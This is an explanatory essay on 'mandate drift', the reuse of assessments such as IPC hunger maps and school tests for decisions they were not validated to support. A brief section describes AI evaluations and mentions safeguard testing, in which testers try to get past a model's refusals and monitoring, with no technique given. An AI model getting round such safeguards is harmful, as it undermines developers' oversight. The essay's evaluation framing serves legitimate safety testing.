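# Mandate drift: how diagnostic assessments get reused beyond their original purpose

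## What these assessments are and what counts as drift

A diagnostic assessment measures a condition, such as hunger in a district, reading in a school, or a dangerous skill in an AI system, so that people can respond to it. Other people then use the result for other purposes. A map that warned of hunger becomes the basis of a budget, or a test meant to help teachers is used to rank schools. Mandate drift happens when an assessment comes to drive a decision that neither its original design nor any later check supports. Food crises are a good place to study it because the agencies involved publish their methods, plans and funding requests.

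### From a survey to a distribution list

Food aid decisions in South Sudan start with household surveys, in which interviewers ask families what they have eaten and what they have sold or given up to get food. Analysts combine the answers with other evidence and grade the severity of each area's situation on the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a five-phase scale used by multiple agencies. They use the results to produce a map and population estimates. The IPC analysis of September 2025 projected that 7.55 million people, 53 percent of the population it covered, would be in Phase 3 ("crisis") or worse between April and July 2026.

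Agencies then use that count in an appeal, a published request to donors for a stated sum. The *South Sudan Humanitarian Needs and Response Plan* (2026) gives both that count and a larger one, the roughly 10 million people who need humanitarian help of any kind. According to Humanitarian Action's *South Sudan*, a page on the UN's site for tracking appeals, the agencies asked at launch for $1.5 billion to reach 4.3 million people, including $1.0 billion for the 4.1 million they considered most urgent.

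Individual agencies also have budgets. The UN's World Food Programme (WFP, 2026) reported a $341 million shortfall for the year in South Sudan. A WFP funding table with the same shortfall lists requirements of $675 million and contributions of $335 million. The last step in the chain is a list of people who receive food. By 31 January, WFP had reached 292,117 people in seven counties through a famine-prevention programme, 77 percent of its target.

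These figures differ because they count different groups: people who need any help, people short of food, people the agencies plan to help, and people one programme has reached. The initial survey is relevant to all four, but less directly to each in turn. An analyst can learn a good deal from it about hunger in a county but almost nothing about whether a particular family should be on the list, since most families were never interviewed.

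Five uses of an assessment recur along the chain, and each answers a different question.

- Early warning: is a crisis coming, where, and how soon? FAO and WFP (2026) (FAO is the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization) named 13 "hunger hotspots" for June to November 2026, where they expected acute food insecurity to deteriorate significantly.
- Diagnosis: how bad is the situation, how many people does it affect, and what is causing it?
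- Budgeting: how much will the response cost, and how should an agency divide the money?
- Fundraising: why should a donor pay for this response, and how much?
- Targeting: which areas, households or persons receive the programme?

The same number can help with several of these uses, but a warning may be useful even while the figures are still rough. A budget also depends on food prices, which roads are open and what other agencies already supply. Targeting within a village requires information about individual households.

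### How the IPC works

The IPC began in Somalia in 2004 and now belongs to a partnership of 15 organisations. Under the IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021), a technical working group runs the process in each country. The government hosts the group where feasible, and the members usually include UN agencies and non-governmental organisations. The group gathers existing surveys, price records, rainfall estimates and harvest reports rather than collecting its own data, then brings analysts together for a workshop that typically lasts a week.

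Household indicators are the most direct evidence. The Food Consumption Score is based on how many days in the past week a household ate each of nine food groups, weighted by nutritional importance. A score of 21 or less normally counts as poor. The Household Hunger Scale covers 30 days and runs from 0 to 6, where 0 matches Phase 1, 1 matches Phase 2, 2 or 3 matches Phase 3, 4 matches Phase 4, and 5 or 6 matches Phase 5. Other indicators record how families cope, for instance by eating next season's seed or selling land. Some of these cannot separate the upper phases. For example, a score of 19 or more on the reduced Coping Strategies Index is consistent with Phase 3, 4 or 5. Child malnutrition and death rates support a classification only where lack of food is a likely cause.

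Analysts rate each piece of evidence on how sound its method is and how well it reflects current conditions. When the evidence for an area meets only the lowest acceptable level, they are allowed to colour the area on the map but not to publish population figures for it.

They then estimate the share of households in each phase. The descriptions below follow *What is the IPC?*, an explainer from the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET).

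| Phase | Condition of a household |
|---|---|
| 1, minimal | Meets food and other essential needs without unusual or unsustainable measures |
| 2, stressed | Has just enough food but cannot afford some other essentials |
| 3, crisis | Has gaps in its food, or avoids them only by using up essential assets or by other crisis measures |
| 4, emergency | Has large gaps, or avoids them only by emergency measures and selling off assets |
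| 5, catastrophe or famine | Has an extreme lack of food even after trying every way of coping |

"Catastrophe" describes a household in Phase 5 and "famine" an area.

The indicators often point to different phases, so analysts have to use judgement as well as measurement. In the manual's example, from Tete in Mozambique in 2016, 44 percent of households had poor food consumption scores, which alone would indicate Phase 4 or worse. The analysts noted that 13 percent score poorly there after the harvest even in a normal year, because the traditional diet relies on cereals and vegetables. Fewer than 10 percent of households had turned to emergency coping. The team settled on Phase 3. Teams are supposed to make such decisions by consensus, which need not be unanimous. A dissenting organisation can record its minority view and, if the dispute concerns Phase 4, request an external review.

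An area's phase is the most severe one for which at least 20 percent of its people are in that phase or a worse one. Famine (phase 5) also requires acute malnutrition in at least 30 percent of children and at least two deaths per 10,000 people per day.

Under the 20 percent rule, a district can be classified in a more severe phase than another even though fewer of its people are in Phase 3 or worse. In the first of two invented districts of equal size, 22 percent of people are in Phase 3, 10 percent in Phase 4 and 3 percent in Phase 5. In the second, the shares are 9, 18 and 3 percent. The first district is classified as Phase 3 because only 13 percent of its people are in Phase 4 or worse. The second, with 21 percent, is classified as Phase 4, although it has fewer people in Phase 3 or worse (30 percent against 35). An official who divides money by the colour of the map will favour the second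 district, and one who divides it by headcount will favour the first, though both have read the IPC correctly.

Every classification is also valid only for a limited period. Projections describe the most likely future, and analysts revise them when their assumptions fail. A later IPC update for South Sudan raised the April to July 2026 projection to 7.8 million people in Phase 3 or worse. It put 73,000 of them in Phase 5, up from 28,000 in the original projection.

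FEWS NET uses the same scale for its own reports. It maps current conditions and two projection periods that together cover eight months. It also marks areas that would probably be at least one phase worse without food aid. FEWS NET describes its analysis as "IPC-compatible", meaning it follows key IPC protocols but does not have to wait for agreement among many partners.

### AI evaluations

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do (capability), tends to do (propensity), or does under stated safeguards (safeguard testing). Many evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The three kinds of test are easiest to tell apart when applied to a single danger, such as an AI system that breaks into computer networks.

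In a capability test, the testers give the system a mock network and good tools and see whether it can break in. They try to draw out its best performance, because a weak attempt would reveal little about the limits of its skill. In a propensity test, they give it an ordinary job that a break-in would make easier and watch whether it attempts one unprompted. In a safeguard test, they pose as attackers, ask for help with a break-in, and try to get past the refusals, filters and monitoring that the developer has put in place.

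A system can have a skill but never use it unprompted, and a system that behaves well on its own can still give way to a determined attacker. A capability score is therefore not enough to show whether a product is safe to release, just as a map is not enough to draw up a food distribution list. But developers, customers and governments all have to make decisions about AI systems, and reusing an existing test result is cheaper than running a new test.

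### Three questions that define mandate drift

The nearest established idea comes from educational testing, where Ho (2013), in *Variety and Drift in the Functions and Purposes of Assessment*, described how testing programmes expand from one purpose to others. Later Ho (2022), in *Improving assessment systems by clarifying testing purposes*, proposed that many disputes about tests become clearer once people specify who is using which scores for what purpose. He argued that no single test can serve all purposes well. Mandate drift keeps that attention to particular uses and adds a question about evidence:

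1. What use did the makers of the assessment state, and what uses did they rule out?
2. What decision did the result in fact come to drive?
3. If that decision lies outside the stated use, did anyone check that the result supports it?

A result drives a decision if a different result would have changed the decision. If an agency settles its budget in March and attaches a hunger map in April, the map did not drive the budget. A check means building a validity argument, which is the reasons and evidence that justify using a result for a particular purpose. Comparing a list of recipients with what visits to a sample of households found would count as a check, if the comparison could have shown that the list was wrong. Long habit does not count, and neither does a donor's willingness to accept the figure.

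The definition leaves out harm and motive. An unsupported use may turn out well by luck, and people who use an assessment beyond its original purpose often do so because they have nothing better.

Planned uses and validated reuses do not count as drift. A planned use is one the makers foresaw, however far it seems from measurement. FAO's *IPC Manual Version 1.1*, published in 2008, noted that the classification of a crisis determines the source and scale of its funding, so it is not drift when a donor gives more to a country with more areas in Phase 4. A validated reuse applies an assessment to a new purpose for which it has passed a check. If a ministry used a hunger survey to plan school meals, and a separate count of children without lunch confirmed the survey's ranking of districts, the reuse would be sound for that purpose.

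Misreading is an error about what a result means, such as believing that everyone in a Phase 4 district faces an emergency, when the rule requires only that a fifth of them do. Drift can occur even when people read the result correctly. Mission drift is a change in an organisation's own purpose, as when a famine charity takes up road building, regardless of how it uses its assessments. In investment, "mandate drift" has an unrelated meaning: a fund manager strays from the strategy a client agreed to.

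### An easy case and a disputed one

Suppose a donor funds food aid in a district, sees that the district is in Phase 3 both before and after, concludes that the aid failed, and ends it. The IPC manual explicitly rules out using its protocols to judge the impact of assistance. If the donor made no separate evaluation, this is mandate drift on all three questions. The donor's conclusion is also poorly supported, because the share of people in Phase 3 or worse could have fallen from 45 to 21 percent without changing the district's phase, and the phase alone doesn't show what would have happened without the aid.

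The disputed case is the use of the Phase 3+ count, the number of people in Phase 3 or worse, as the number of people in need of food aid. There are good reasons to treat this as a planned use. The manual says its estimates are meant to inform the scale of a response, and it mentions UN response plans by name. The Food Security Cluster's *Integrated Phase Classification*, a handbook page for officials who coordinate food agencies in an emergency, says that the IPC helps identify people in need in their sector.

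Yet the same manual warns that the Phase 3+ count is not necessarily the full population in need. The count describes conditions with aid already in place, so it leaves out families who are in Phase 2 only because they receive rations. Suppose 40,000 people in a district would be in Phase 3 or worse without aid, and rations keep 15,000 of them in Phase 2. The IPC count is then 25,000, and a budget for 25,000 rations would cut off the 15,000 people who need rations to stay in Phase 2. Treating the count as the total in need therefore understates need, whereas a critic of fundraising might expect it to overstate need.

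FEWS NET (2026) instead estimates how many people need food aid to prevent Phase 3 or worse. For South Sudan it gave a range of 8.0 to 8.99 million, with the peak between July and September. That is above the IPC's 7.8 million, but the two estimates also cover different months and come from different analysts, so the gap does not measure the undercount.

Using the Phase 3+ count to judge the rough size of a response is therefore an intended use. It becomes drift when planners budget as if the count were the whole need, without adding back the people whom aid is keeping out of Phase 3. The manual states that it has no protocol for that correction, and the Food Security Cluster page advises further analysis before setting ration sizes. Whether a particular plan has drifted depends on whether its planners made the correction and what data they used.

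## Theory: why a sound result can be wrong for a new use

A result can be accurate and still be poor evidence for a decision it was not meant to inform. Researchers in educational testing have studied this problem for decades, because schools and governments use the same scores to place pupils, compare schools and judge policies. Their theory applies to hunger maps with few changes.

### Validity belongs to a use

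In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick defined validity as a judgement of how far evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from scores and the actions they base on them. Validity in this sense is not a fixed property of a test, like its number of questions, though people often call tests valid or invalid as if it were. Messick used "score" broadly enough to include measures of groups and institutions, such as school dropout rates, so a district's phase also counts as a score.

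An assessment can go wrong by leaving out part of what it should measure or by measuring something else too. A mathematics test written in difficult prose also measures reading skill, so poor readers get scores that understate their mathematical ability. Whether this is an error depends on the use. It is an error if a college wants to know who understands the mathematics, but with the same questions and scores, reading skill is useful information if the college wants to predict who will pass a course with a long reading list. Similarly, a nutritionist studying diets would use the poor food consumption scores from Tete in Mozambique without adjustment, while an analyst looking for a sudden loss of food has to allow for the local diet.

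Messick therefore held that someone applying a score may need more than general evidence about what it means. They may also need evidence that the score is relevant to the new purpose and that the benefits of using it there outweigh the drawbacks. He counted the social consequences of testing as evidence too, but held that harm makes a use invalid only when it comes from a fault in the measurement. If a fair test shows that pupils at one school read badly and families then leave, the town has a social policy problem, but the test may still be valid.

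### From an answer to a decision

The measurement theorist Michael Kane turned this view into a method. The person who proposes a use writes down every inference and assumption needed to get from someone's test performance to the final decision. A reviewer then judges whether the reasoning is complete and coherent, and whether each step is plausible.

Messick describes an early application, to a test that sends students to either remedial algebra or calculus. The analysis covered seven assumptions, but he noticed that it had missed another, that strength in some algebra skills should make up for weakness in others, as it does in a total score. Separate pass marks for each skill might place students better, so the test could measure algebra well and still send students to the wrong course.

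For a hunger survey that ends in a ration budget, the chain might look like this:

1. Families' answers describe what they really ate and did.
2. The families in the sample represent the district.
3. The indicators reflect a lack of food rather than custom or taste.
4. Conditions will stay close to those the analysts assumed.
5. The planners know how much food people lack and what it costs to deliver.
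6. Rations are a reasonable way to spend the money.

An early warning relies on the first four steps. A budget also relies on the last two, which better interviewing cannot supply. The problem with targeting arises earlier, at step 2, because most families were never in the sample.

The main American rulebook for testing, the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing, takes the same approach. The American Educational Research Association (AERA) publishes it jointly with the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education, according to AERA's press release *New Revision of Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing Just Released* (2014). The 2014 edition covers new uses of existing tests. Under the Standards, each intended interpretation needs validation, and it is incorrect to speak of "the validity of the test" without saying what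 for. Evidence that a mathematics test places students in the right course does not show that a school can use it to evaluate teachers. The developer supplies evidence for the intended uses, and anyone who proposes a different use supplies the evidence for it. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, applies the same principle to an AI benchmark, which he offers for diagnosis and not for certifying or ranking systems.

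### One school test and its many uses

England's national curriculum tests show how many uses one assessment can have. Newton (2007) wrote *Evaluating assessment systems* for a parliamentary inquiry while he was head of assessment research at the regulator's standards division. He listed 22 kinds of use for educational results and judged that the national tests probably served 14 of them. He got that figure by excluding uses that clearly did not apply, such as professional licensing, and a few he thought doubtful, so it is an informed estimate rather than a survey of what schools did.

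Newton's most useful distinction is between two inferences. The design-inference is what the makers built the test to support. For the science test that pupils sat at the end of primary school, this was a pupil's level of attainment on the day. The use-inference is what somebody needs to believe to act on the result, and Newton gave several examples for the same test.

| Who uses the result, and for what | What that person infers |
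|---|---|
| A head of science sorting new pupils into sets | Attainment at the start of the autumn term |
| A teacher setting a pupil's target | Attainment about three years later |
| A tutor advising a pupil to take three sciences | General aptitude for science |
| Parents choosing a school by its combined results | Quality of teaching |
| A politician judging policy by national trends | Quality of education in the country |

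Even if the test measures attainment on the day without error, its scores suit some uses better than others. The head of science can still rely on them fairly well, since the autumn term is only months away. The politician has much less reason to rely on them. After a new curriculum is introduced, average scores tend to rise for some years as teachers get used to the material and the form of the test. Newton thought such a rise inevitable, and it could happen without teaching in general getting any better. A politician who took it as proof of a successful policy would therefore be drawing the wrong conclusion, even though the scores were accurate.

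Newton expected accuracy to fall as the use-inference moved further from the design-inference. He based this on reasoning and did not report measurements for each use. He acknowledged the awkward consequence that the inferences that matter most to the public, about teachers and policies, are the hardest to validate.

### The argument step by step

The case against unchecked reuse has four premises and a conclusion.

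1. A result supports a decision only through an inference about something on which the decision depends.
2. Different decisions often depend on different things, so they require different inferences from the same result.
3. Evidence for one inference supports another only as far as the two share assumptions.
4. The makers of an assessment gather evidence mainly for the inferences they intend.
5. So a new use that requires a different inference needs evidence for whatever the original work did not cover.

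The second premise includes the word "often" because some new uses require the same inference as the old one, or a weaker one. For example, if a survey establishes that at least 50,000 people in a district lack food, and an agency later opens offices in every district with at least 10,000 such people, the original evidence is enough to show that the district qualifies. The agency only has to compare the two inferences to check this.

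Most real disputes concern the third premise. An official who divides a budget by severity usually believes that hungrier districts also cost more to feed, and so treats evidence of severity as evidence of cost. This belief may well be true in a particular country, but it is a factual claim that past spending records could show to be false.

Testing specialists disagree about whether "validity" should cover both the support for what a score means and the support for using it. Cizek (2016), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that these two concerns are incompatible and should have separate methods. Shepard (2016) replies that a test's purpose shapes its design from the start, so validity research should be organised around particular uses.

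This dispute matters less for mandate drift than the long debate in the journals might suggest, because on either view an unsupported use needs a defence. The disagreement affects who must provide it. On a strict reading of Cizek's division, IPC analysts could defend the meaning of a Phase 4 rating and leave the donor to defend its use in a budget. Shepard's view makes the two harder to separate, because analysts who know that donors will divide money by the rating have a reason to study how well it serves that purpose. The Standards offer a workable compromise by making developers responsible for the uses they intend, which is why the manuals' statements of purpose matter so much.

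### Two districts with the same rating

*Inside the black box*, a working paper on the IPC, gives two sets of phase shares that show how much variation a single rating can cover. The following numbers apply them to two districts of 100,000 people each.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Phase 2 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Phase 3 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Phase 4 | 10,000 | 80,000 |
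| Phase 5 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Phase 4 or worse | 20,000 | 85,000 |

The 20 percent rule puts both districts in Phase 4. If a donor sends 50,000 rations to each because they are the same colour on the map, District A receives 30,000 more rations than it has people in Phase 4 or worse, and District B receives 35,000 too few. Both ratings are correct, but the donor needed to know how many people in each district were in Phase 4 or worse.

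Counts of people would improve the division but wouldn't fully determine it. District A has twice as many people in Phase 5 as District B, so an agency with one medical team might reasonably send the team to A and most of the food to B. The IPC also publishes no counts where evidence is limited.

If the districts are in different countries, the donor also has to assume that analysts in both would grade similar evidence the same way. *Inside the black box* examines 1,849 assessments from 15 countries between 2019 and 2023. Nearly all followed the IPC's guidance, but that guidance permits a wide range of results for the same indicators, and national teams gave the indicators different weights. Local differences justify some of this variation, as they did in Tete. Variation between countries matters more to a donor ranking them against one another than to a team warning its own government. According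 to the paper, agencies use IPC assessments to help allocate about $6 billion in aid a year.

### One forecast, three different numbers

Forecasts pose another problem because the best single number depends on what the user will do with it. For example, a hypothetical forecast might estimate how many people in a district will need food next season.

| People in need | Probability |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.5 |
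| 200,000 | 0.3 |
| 400,000 | 0.2 |

The most likely figure is 100,000. The mean is 0.5 × 100,000 + 0.3 × 200,000 + 0.2 × 400,000 = 190,000. The bad case is 400,000.

A manager drawing up an ordinary work plan can sensibly start from the most likely figure, 100,000, and adjust later. A finance office needs the mean, 190,000, even though no single district will ever have exactly that many people in need. If the office funds ten such districts, it should expect a total need of 1.9 million, and a budget based on the most likely figures would cover only 1 million. The mean is safest when the districts face separate risks. If one drought could strike all ten together, the total might reach 4 million, and the office would want a reserve.

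An official deciding whether to raise the alarm has to consider the bad case and the cost of being unprepared for it. Suppose storing a ration in advance costs $5, flying one in late costs $40, and there is a 0.2 chance that the district will need the last 200,000 rations. The expected cost of waiting is then 0.2 × $40, or $8, for each of those rations. That is more than $5, so the agency should stock for 400,000 people. If late delivery cost only $20, the same forecast would give an expected cost of waiting of $4, and stocking for 200,000 would be enough.

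IPC projections describe the most likely future. When the bad outcomes are much further from the likely one than the good outcomes are, as in this example, a budget that treats the projection as an average will be too small. A forecaster could avoid the problem by publishing the whole distribution. Someone given only the figure of 100,000 cannot work out the other two.

### A district rate and a list of households

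In a district of 10,000 households where exactly 25 percent are in crisis, an agency with food for 2,500 households would have enough for every household in crisis. But if it knows only the rate and picks households at random, it should expect only 625 of its choices to be in crisis. The other 1,875 rations would go to households that are not in crisis, and 1,875 households in crisis would get nothing. Statisticians use the term "ecological fallacy" for inferring the characteristics of individuals from a figure about their group.

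A short household questionnaire would help. Suppose it identifies 80 percent of the families in crisis and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. The agency's list then has 2,000 families in crisis and 750 that are not, so 73 percent of the listed families are in crisis. Another 500 families in crisis are missing from the list.

The district rate still matters because it affects how far the agency can trust the questionnaire. In a district where only 5 percent of households are in crisis, the same questions would flag 400 families correctly and 950 wrongly, so only 30 percent of the flagged families would be in crisis. If 90 percent of households were in crisis, an agency might sensibly skip the questionnaire and feed everyone, since identifying the remaining tenth could cost more than it saved. A high rate can therefore support a decision to feed a whole area, but an agency cannot use it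 to choose which families to feed when food is short.

### What a budget needs besides a severity rating

The food cost of a response comes from a simple multiplication:

**cost = people × shortfall per person per month × cost per unit of food × months**

Suppose 85,000 people each lack 9 kilograms of cereal a month for four months, and cereal costs $1.20 a kilogram including delivery. The food costs about $3.7 million. If they each lack 5 kilograms a month for three months, and the price is $0.80 a kilogram, it costs about $1.0 million. The first cost is 3.6 times the second for the same number of people.

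| Term | What an IPC analysis offers | What the planner still needs |
|---|---|---|
| People | Estimates by phase, where the evidence allows | A correction for existing aid, and other agencies' plans |
| Shortfall | A general description, such as "large gaps" | Kilograms, calories or cash per person |
| Unit cost | Nothing | Food prices, transport, storage and staff |
| Months | The period for which the classification holds | The time until people can feed themselves again |

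Without the population table, the area's phase supplies none of these terms. Even the household indicators help only to a limited extent with the shortfall. The Food Consumption Score counts the days on which a family eats a food rather than the amount, and a family can eat maize every day and still eat too little of it.

Because the terms multiply, their errors do too. If a planner sets all four terms 20 percent too high, the total is 1.2⁴ times the right figure, or slightly more than double. A more precise count of hungry people would do little to correct this, so it would be unfair to blame an IPC estimate for a bad budget before checking the other three terms.

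### When the use changes the result

In the examples so far, the result stays the same but someone draws the wrong conclusion from it. Reuse can also fail because people respond to the new stakes in ways that change the result.

Campbell's law, which the social scientist Donald Campbell described in the 1970s, holds that the more heavily officials rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. The economist Charles Goodhart made a related observation about monetary policy in 1975, now known as Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government tries to use it for control.

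The two laws overlap, but the second requires no dishonesty. Suppose that families in a region sell goats when food runs short, so goat sales are a good sign of hunger. If an agency then gives rations to every family that has sold a goat, some families who are managing well will openly sell one because the ration is worth more than the goat. Sales will rise and no longer follow hunger. Campbell's law covers this and also manipulation, such as a local official sending the surveyors to the worst villages. A government that fears embarrassment has the opposite incentive, to keep the numbers low.

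Near a threshold, a small distortion can change the result. If 18 percent of people in a district are truly in Phase 4 or worse, exaggeration that shifts another 2 percent into that group would change the district's rating. This is why researchers look for bunching, an unexpected pile-up of scores beside a threshold.

The closest parallel is in schools, where Ho warns that conflicting purposes for a test can corrupt each other and threaten good teaching. Newton argued that high stakes can corrupt teachers' own assessments of their pupils as well as formal tests, so replacing the test may not remove the cause. He acknowledged in 2007 that, after more than a decade of national testing in England, there were many anecdotes about damage to teaching but remarkably little systematic documentation.

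Both laws apply even when an assessment is used as intended. Donors who give more money to countries with worse IPC ratings are using the IPC as its makers foresaw, but they still create a temptation to exaggerate. The laws also affect what counts as a good check. A comparison made before money depended on a score may no longer hold afterwards, because the people who supply the data have new reasons to slant it. The check then has to be repeated under the new conditions, preferably against information that cannot earn anyone a larger share of the money. Messick had a more general version of this in mind when he called validation a continuing process.

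### Function creep

Writers on surveillance and data protection use the term "function creep" for the expansion of a system beyond its original purpose. Ordinary innovation also gives existing systems new uses, but the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops argues in *The concept of function creep* (2021) that function creep changes the character of a data system without people properly recognising the change, so it escapes the debate it deserves. A city might install cameras to bill drivers for using a road and later let the police search the recordings for suspects. Each such extension looks like a small technical step, but together they turn a payment system into a means of tracking people.

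The idea helps to explain why assessments drift without anyone deciding that they should. Deriving a headcount from a map seems a minor step, and so does putting that headcount into a budget. By the time someone uses the budget to decide who is left off a distribution list, they are working several documents away from the original survey.

Koops, however, was concerned with recognition and debate, whereas mandate drift concerns evidence, so function creep and mandate drift can each occur without the other. If a parliament argued in public for a month and then voted to fund schools by a test that nobody had checked for that purpose, that would be mandate drift without function creep. A ministry might also quietly put hunger data to a new use that an earlier study happens to support, which would be function creep without mandate drift. Citizens could still object to the secrecy, but not to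 a lack of evidence.

### The cost of checking

Checking every use of an assessment thoroughly takes a lot of work. Newton wanted evaluators to examine each use separately for its technical accuracy, moral defensibility, social defensibility, legality, cost and political viability, which makes 84 analyses for the 14 likely uses of the national tests. He also wanted them to include unofficial and even forbidden uses, and to evaluate any proposed replacement the same way. He conceded that probably no assessment system had ever been evaluated this way.

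Reuse also has advantages. A new survey takes money and staff from the response and puts hungry families through another interview. Separate assessments can also do harm. *Inside the black box* recounts that before the IPC existed, agencies and governments in the same country often assessed hunger at the same time and reached different conclusions, and the confusion slowed the response. A shared assessment that serves several purposes imperfectly may be much better than five that contradict one another.

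Given this objection, it is unreasonable to demand a full study of every use, but still reasonable to demand checks in proportion to the stakes. A teacher who misjudges a pupil from a classroom quiz will usually find out within days, whereas a mistaken exam result can close off opportunities for years. Newton concluded that high-stakes uses can tolerate less error. Messick likewise asked for a compelling argument from the available evidence, rather than every kind of evidence, and cited earlier advice to prioritise research where uncertainty is greatest, the likely yield is high and the cost is reasonable.

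The first check takes little effort. The user writes down what the decision depends on, compares it with what the assessment's makers say the result means, and looks for warnings in the manual. If the two differ and the decision is easy to reverse, a quick comparison with existing records may be enough. An agency about to remove thousands of families from a ration list has reason to visit a sample of them first. Newton thought schools might be best served by two or three parallel systems, each with three or four uses, as a compromise between using one test for too many purposes and having a separate test for each.

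Emergencies are harder because the stakes are highest and there is the least time to check. An official with an old map and a week to act may be right to use the map if the alternative is to guess or wait. This is still mandate drift under the definition used here, but it may be entirely defensible. The official can treat the allocation as provisional, hold back some of the food, and correct the list as field reports come in.

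Proportionate checking also requires somebody to judge how bad the errors would be. Newton asked whose values should count in that judgement and found no clear answer. An agency that reuses a survey saves the cost of a new one, while the families it wrongly leaves out suffer most of the harm. If the agency alone decides how much checking is worthwhile, it therefore has an incentive to check too little.

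## Documents and funding records from food-crisis assessment

### What the IPC's makers say it is for

Since the IPC began in 2004, the people behind it have meant it to help donors and agencies allocate aid. Frankenberger and Verduijn (2011), in *Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) End of Project Evaluation*, traced that aim to the system's origins in Somalia. IPC Global Partners (2008), in the *Integrated Food Security Phase Classification Technical Manual Version 1.1*, argued that decision makers with limited resources have to know how crises compare before they can direct aid to the people most in need. Using the IPC to allocate aid broadly between countries is therefore a planned use and not a clear case of drift.

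It was less clear how far the IPC should go beyond rating severity. In 2008 every phase came with a list of suggested responses. The list for Phase 3 included support for livelihoods and some help with water, shelter and health, while the list for Phase 5 called for comprehensive help with basic needs. The Global IPC Partnership's *Final Evaluation Integrated Food Security Phase Classification* (2009), an independent evaluation, found that some people thought the partners were introducing a tool for classifying severity, while others expected a whole package with early warning and advice on response. It warned that this confusion could threaten the IPC's relevance. It recommended confining the IPC's core to classifying the severity of food insecurity in an area at a given time, with everything else optional.

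The *Integrated Food Security Phase Classification Technical Manual Version 2.0* (IPC Global Partners, 2012) still described the IPC as helping to answer where to allocate resources, to whom, and to how many people. But it replaced the earlier suggested activities with broader objectives and left the choice of response to a separate stage called response analysis, in which planners consider logistics, money and security, and choose between food, cash and vouchers. IPC Global Partners' 2021 manual stated that the IPC is not a response analysis tool and is not meant to be one. It also called the IPC valuable for advocacy and for preparing UN needs overviews and response plans.

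Other official descriptions of the IPC are looser. FAO's *Integrated Food Security Phase Classification* (2023), a page from the agency's evaluation office, lists "recommendations for response" as one of the IPC's three key components. An official who had read only that page might reasonably expect a Phase 4 rating to come with advice on what to buy, and could overstep the IPC's limits in good faith. The manual is the better authority on intended use because analysts have to follow it.

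### What people use it for

By 2011, governments and UN agencies were already using the IPC. Frankenberger and Verduijn reported that Uganda's government in 2008 and Kenya's in 2009 had given direct assistance to drought-affected farming and herding communities on the basis of IPC analysis. In Burundi and the Democratic Republic of Congo, the UN's humanitarian coordination office (OCHA) regularly used IPC maps to develop its yearly action plans. WFP committees consulted IPC products when they reviewed country programmes.

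The Ugandan and Kenyan examples are stronger evidence that the IPC drove a decision, because the evaluators linked the assistance directly to the analysis. A committee that consults a map might have approved the same programme without it.

FAO's *Final Evaluation of the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification Global Strategic Programme* (2019), which covers 2014 to 2018, gives the fullest account of who uses the IPC. Donors were the main users of the acute food insecurity scale, mainly to make funding decisions and for targeting. Non-governmental organisations used it for high-level planning, and for lobbying and fundraising with donors. Government officials used it less, although a government usually has to endorse an analysis before its release. FAO and WFP relied on it for high-level decisions about resources, but were more likely to use their own surveys for detailed decisions about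 programmes and targeting.

The evaluators drew on interviews, visits to four countries, remote interviews about three more, and an online survey of IPC users. This evidence covers what people reported doing, so it cannot establish what they would have decided without the IPC. In the survey, 80 percent of respondents fully or mostly agreed that the acute scale met their needs. Where it fell short, users wanted results for smaller areas and more information about which groups needed help and what kind of help they needed.

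The partners clearly intend the acute scale to be used for early warning, and the manuals provide for projections. But FAO's evaluators judged that the scale was less good at early warning than at describing current conditions, and they noted that nobody had ever tested the projections against what later happened. Early warning belongs to the original design, so it is not mandate drift, even though it has little evidence behind it. A donor who acts on a projection still has the same practical reason as in a case of drift to ask how often past projections came true.

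The evaluators recommended closer monitoring of how people use the IPC. The next evaluation, FAO's *Evaluation of the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) Global Strategic Programme* (2022), again covered use and usefulness, along with governance, equity and gender.

### Four uses under the three questions

Broad allocation passes the first question, but more specific uses need separate answers.

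| Use | What the makers intended | What the result came to drive | Check for this use | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting people in need | Informing the scale of a response | The UN's yearly estimates of need | No protocol corrects for aid already in place | Intended for rough scale; drift if planners treat the count as the whole need |
| Determining famine | One phase among five in 2008; a global standard by 2021 | Famine declarations and larger responses | Special evidence rules and a review of each case | Became an intended use with its own safeguards |
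| Choosing households | Describing broad social groups only | Mainly the choice of areas | A household survey could supply one | Drift if a list of recipients depends on the phase alone |
| Evidence in court | Informing donors, agencies and governments | Judgements about urgent risk | Judges weigh it against other evidence | Relevant to severity; insufficient for blame or intent |

**People in need.** The UN uses IPC results to calculate how many people will need humanitarian help in the coming year. FAO's evaluators found that the population estimates were among the most influential data for allocating resources and among the most questioned, because users doubted how analysts calculated them and how accurate they were. Planners also have to correct for existing aid, as described in the first section.

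The famine researchers Daniel Maxwell and Peter Hailey point out that the IPC was not specifically designed as the main tool for determining famine. The 2008 manual included famine as Phase 5, with thresholds for deaths and malnutrition, but at the time analysts weighed the evidence as a whole and did not need every indicator to be present. The UN used the IPC as its reference for declaring famine in Somalia in 2011, and by 2019 FAO's evaluators described it as the de facto mechanism for such declarations.

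The rules became stricter as the role grew. To classify a famine, the 2021 manual requires reliable evidence on food consumption or livelihoods, on malnutrition and on deaths, followed by a separate famine review of each case. If the evidence is more limited but still meets a minimum standard, analysts can classify an area as "Famine Likely", which should prompt immediate action and urgent data collection. Famine determination is now an intended use, whether or not it was in 2011.

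That check covers only whether the label is right, so it does not justify waiting for the label before sending aid. Suppose 1.6 people per 10,000 die each day in a county of 200,000. That is 32 deaths a day, against 40 at the famine threshold. A donor who waited for the threshold would give nothing during a month in which 960 people died, though some of those deaths would have happened in normal times. IPC Global Partners warn against using the label this way. They say Phase 4 already requires urgent action to save lives, and that any response that starts after a famine classification is late.

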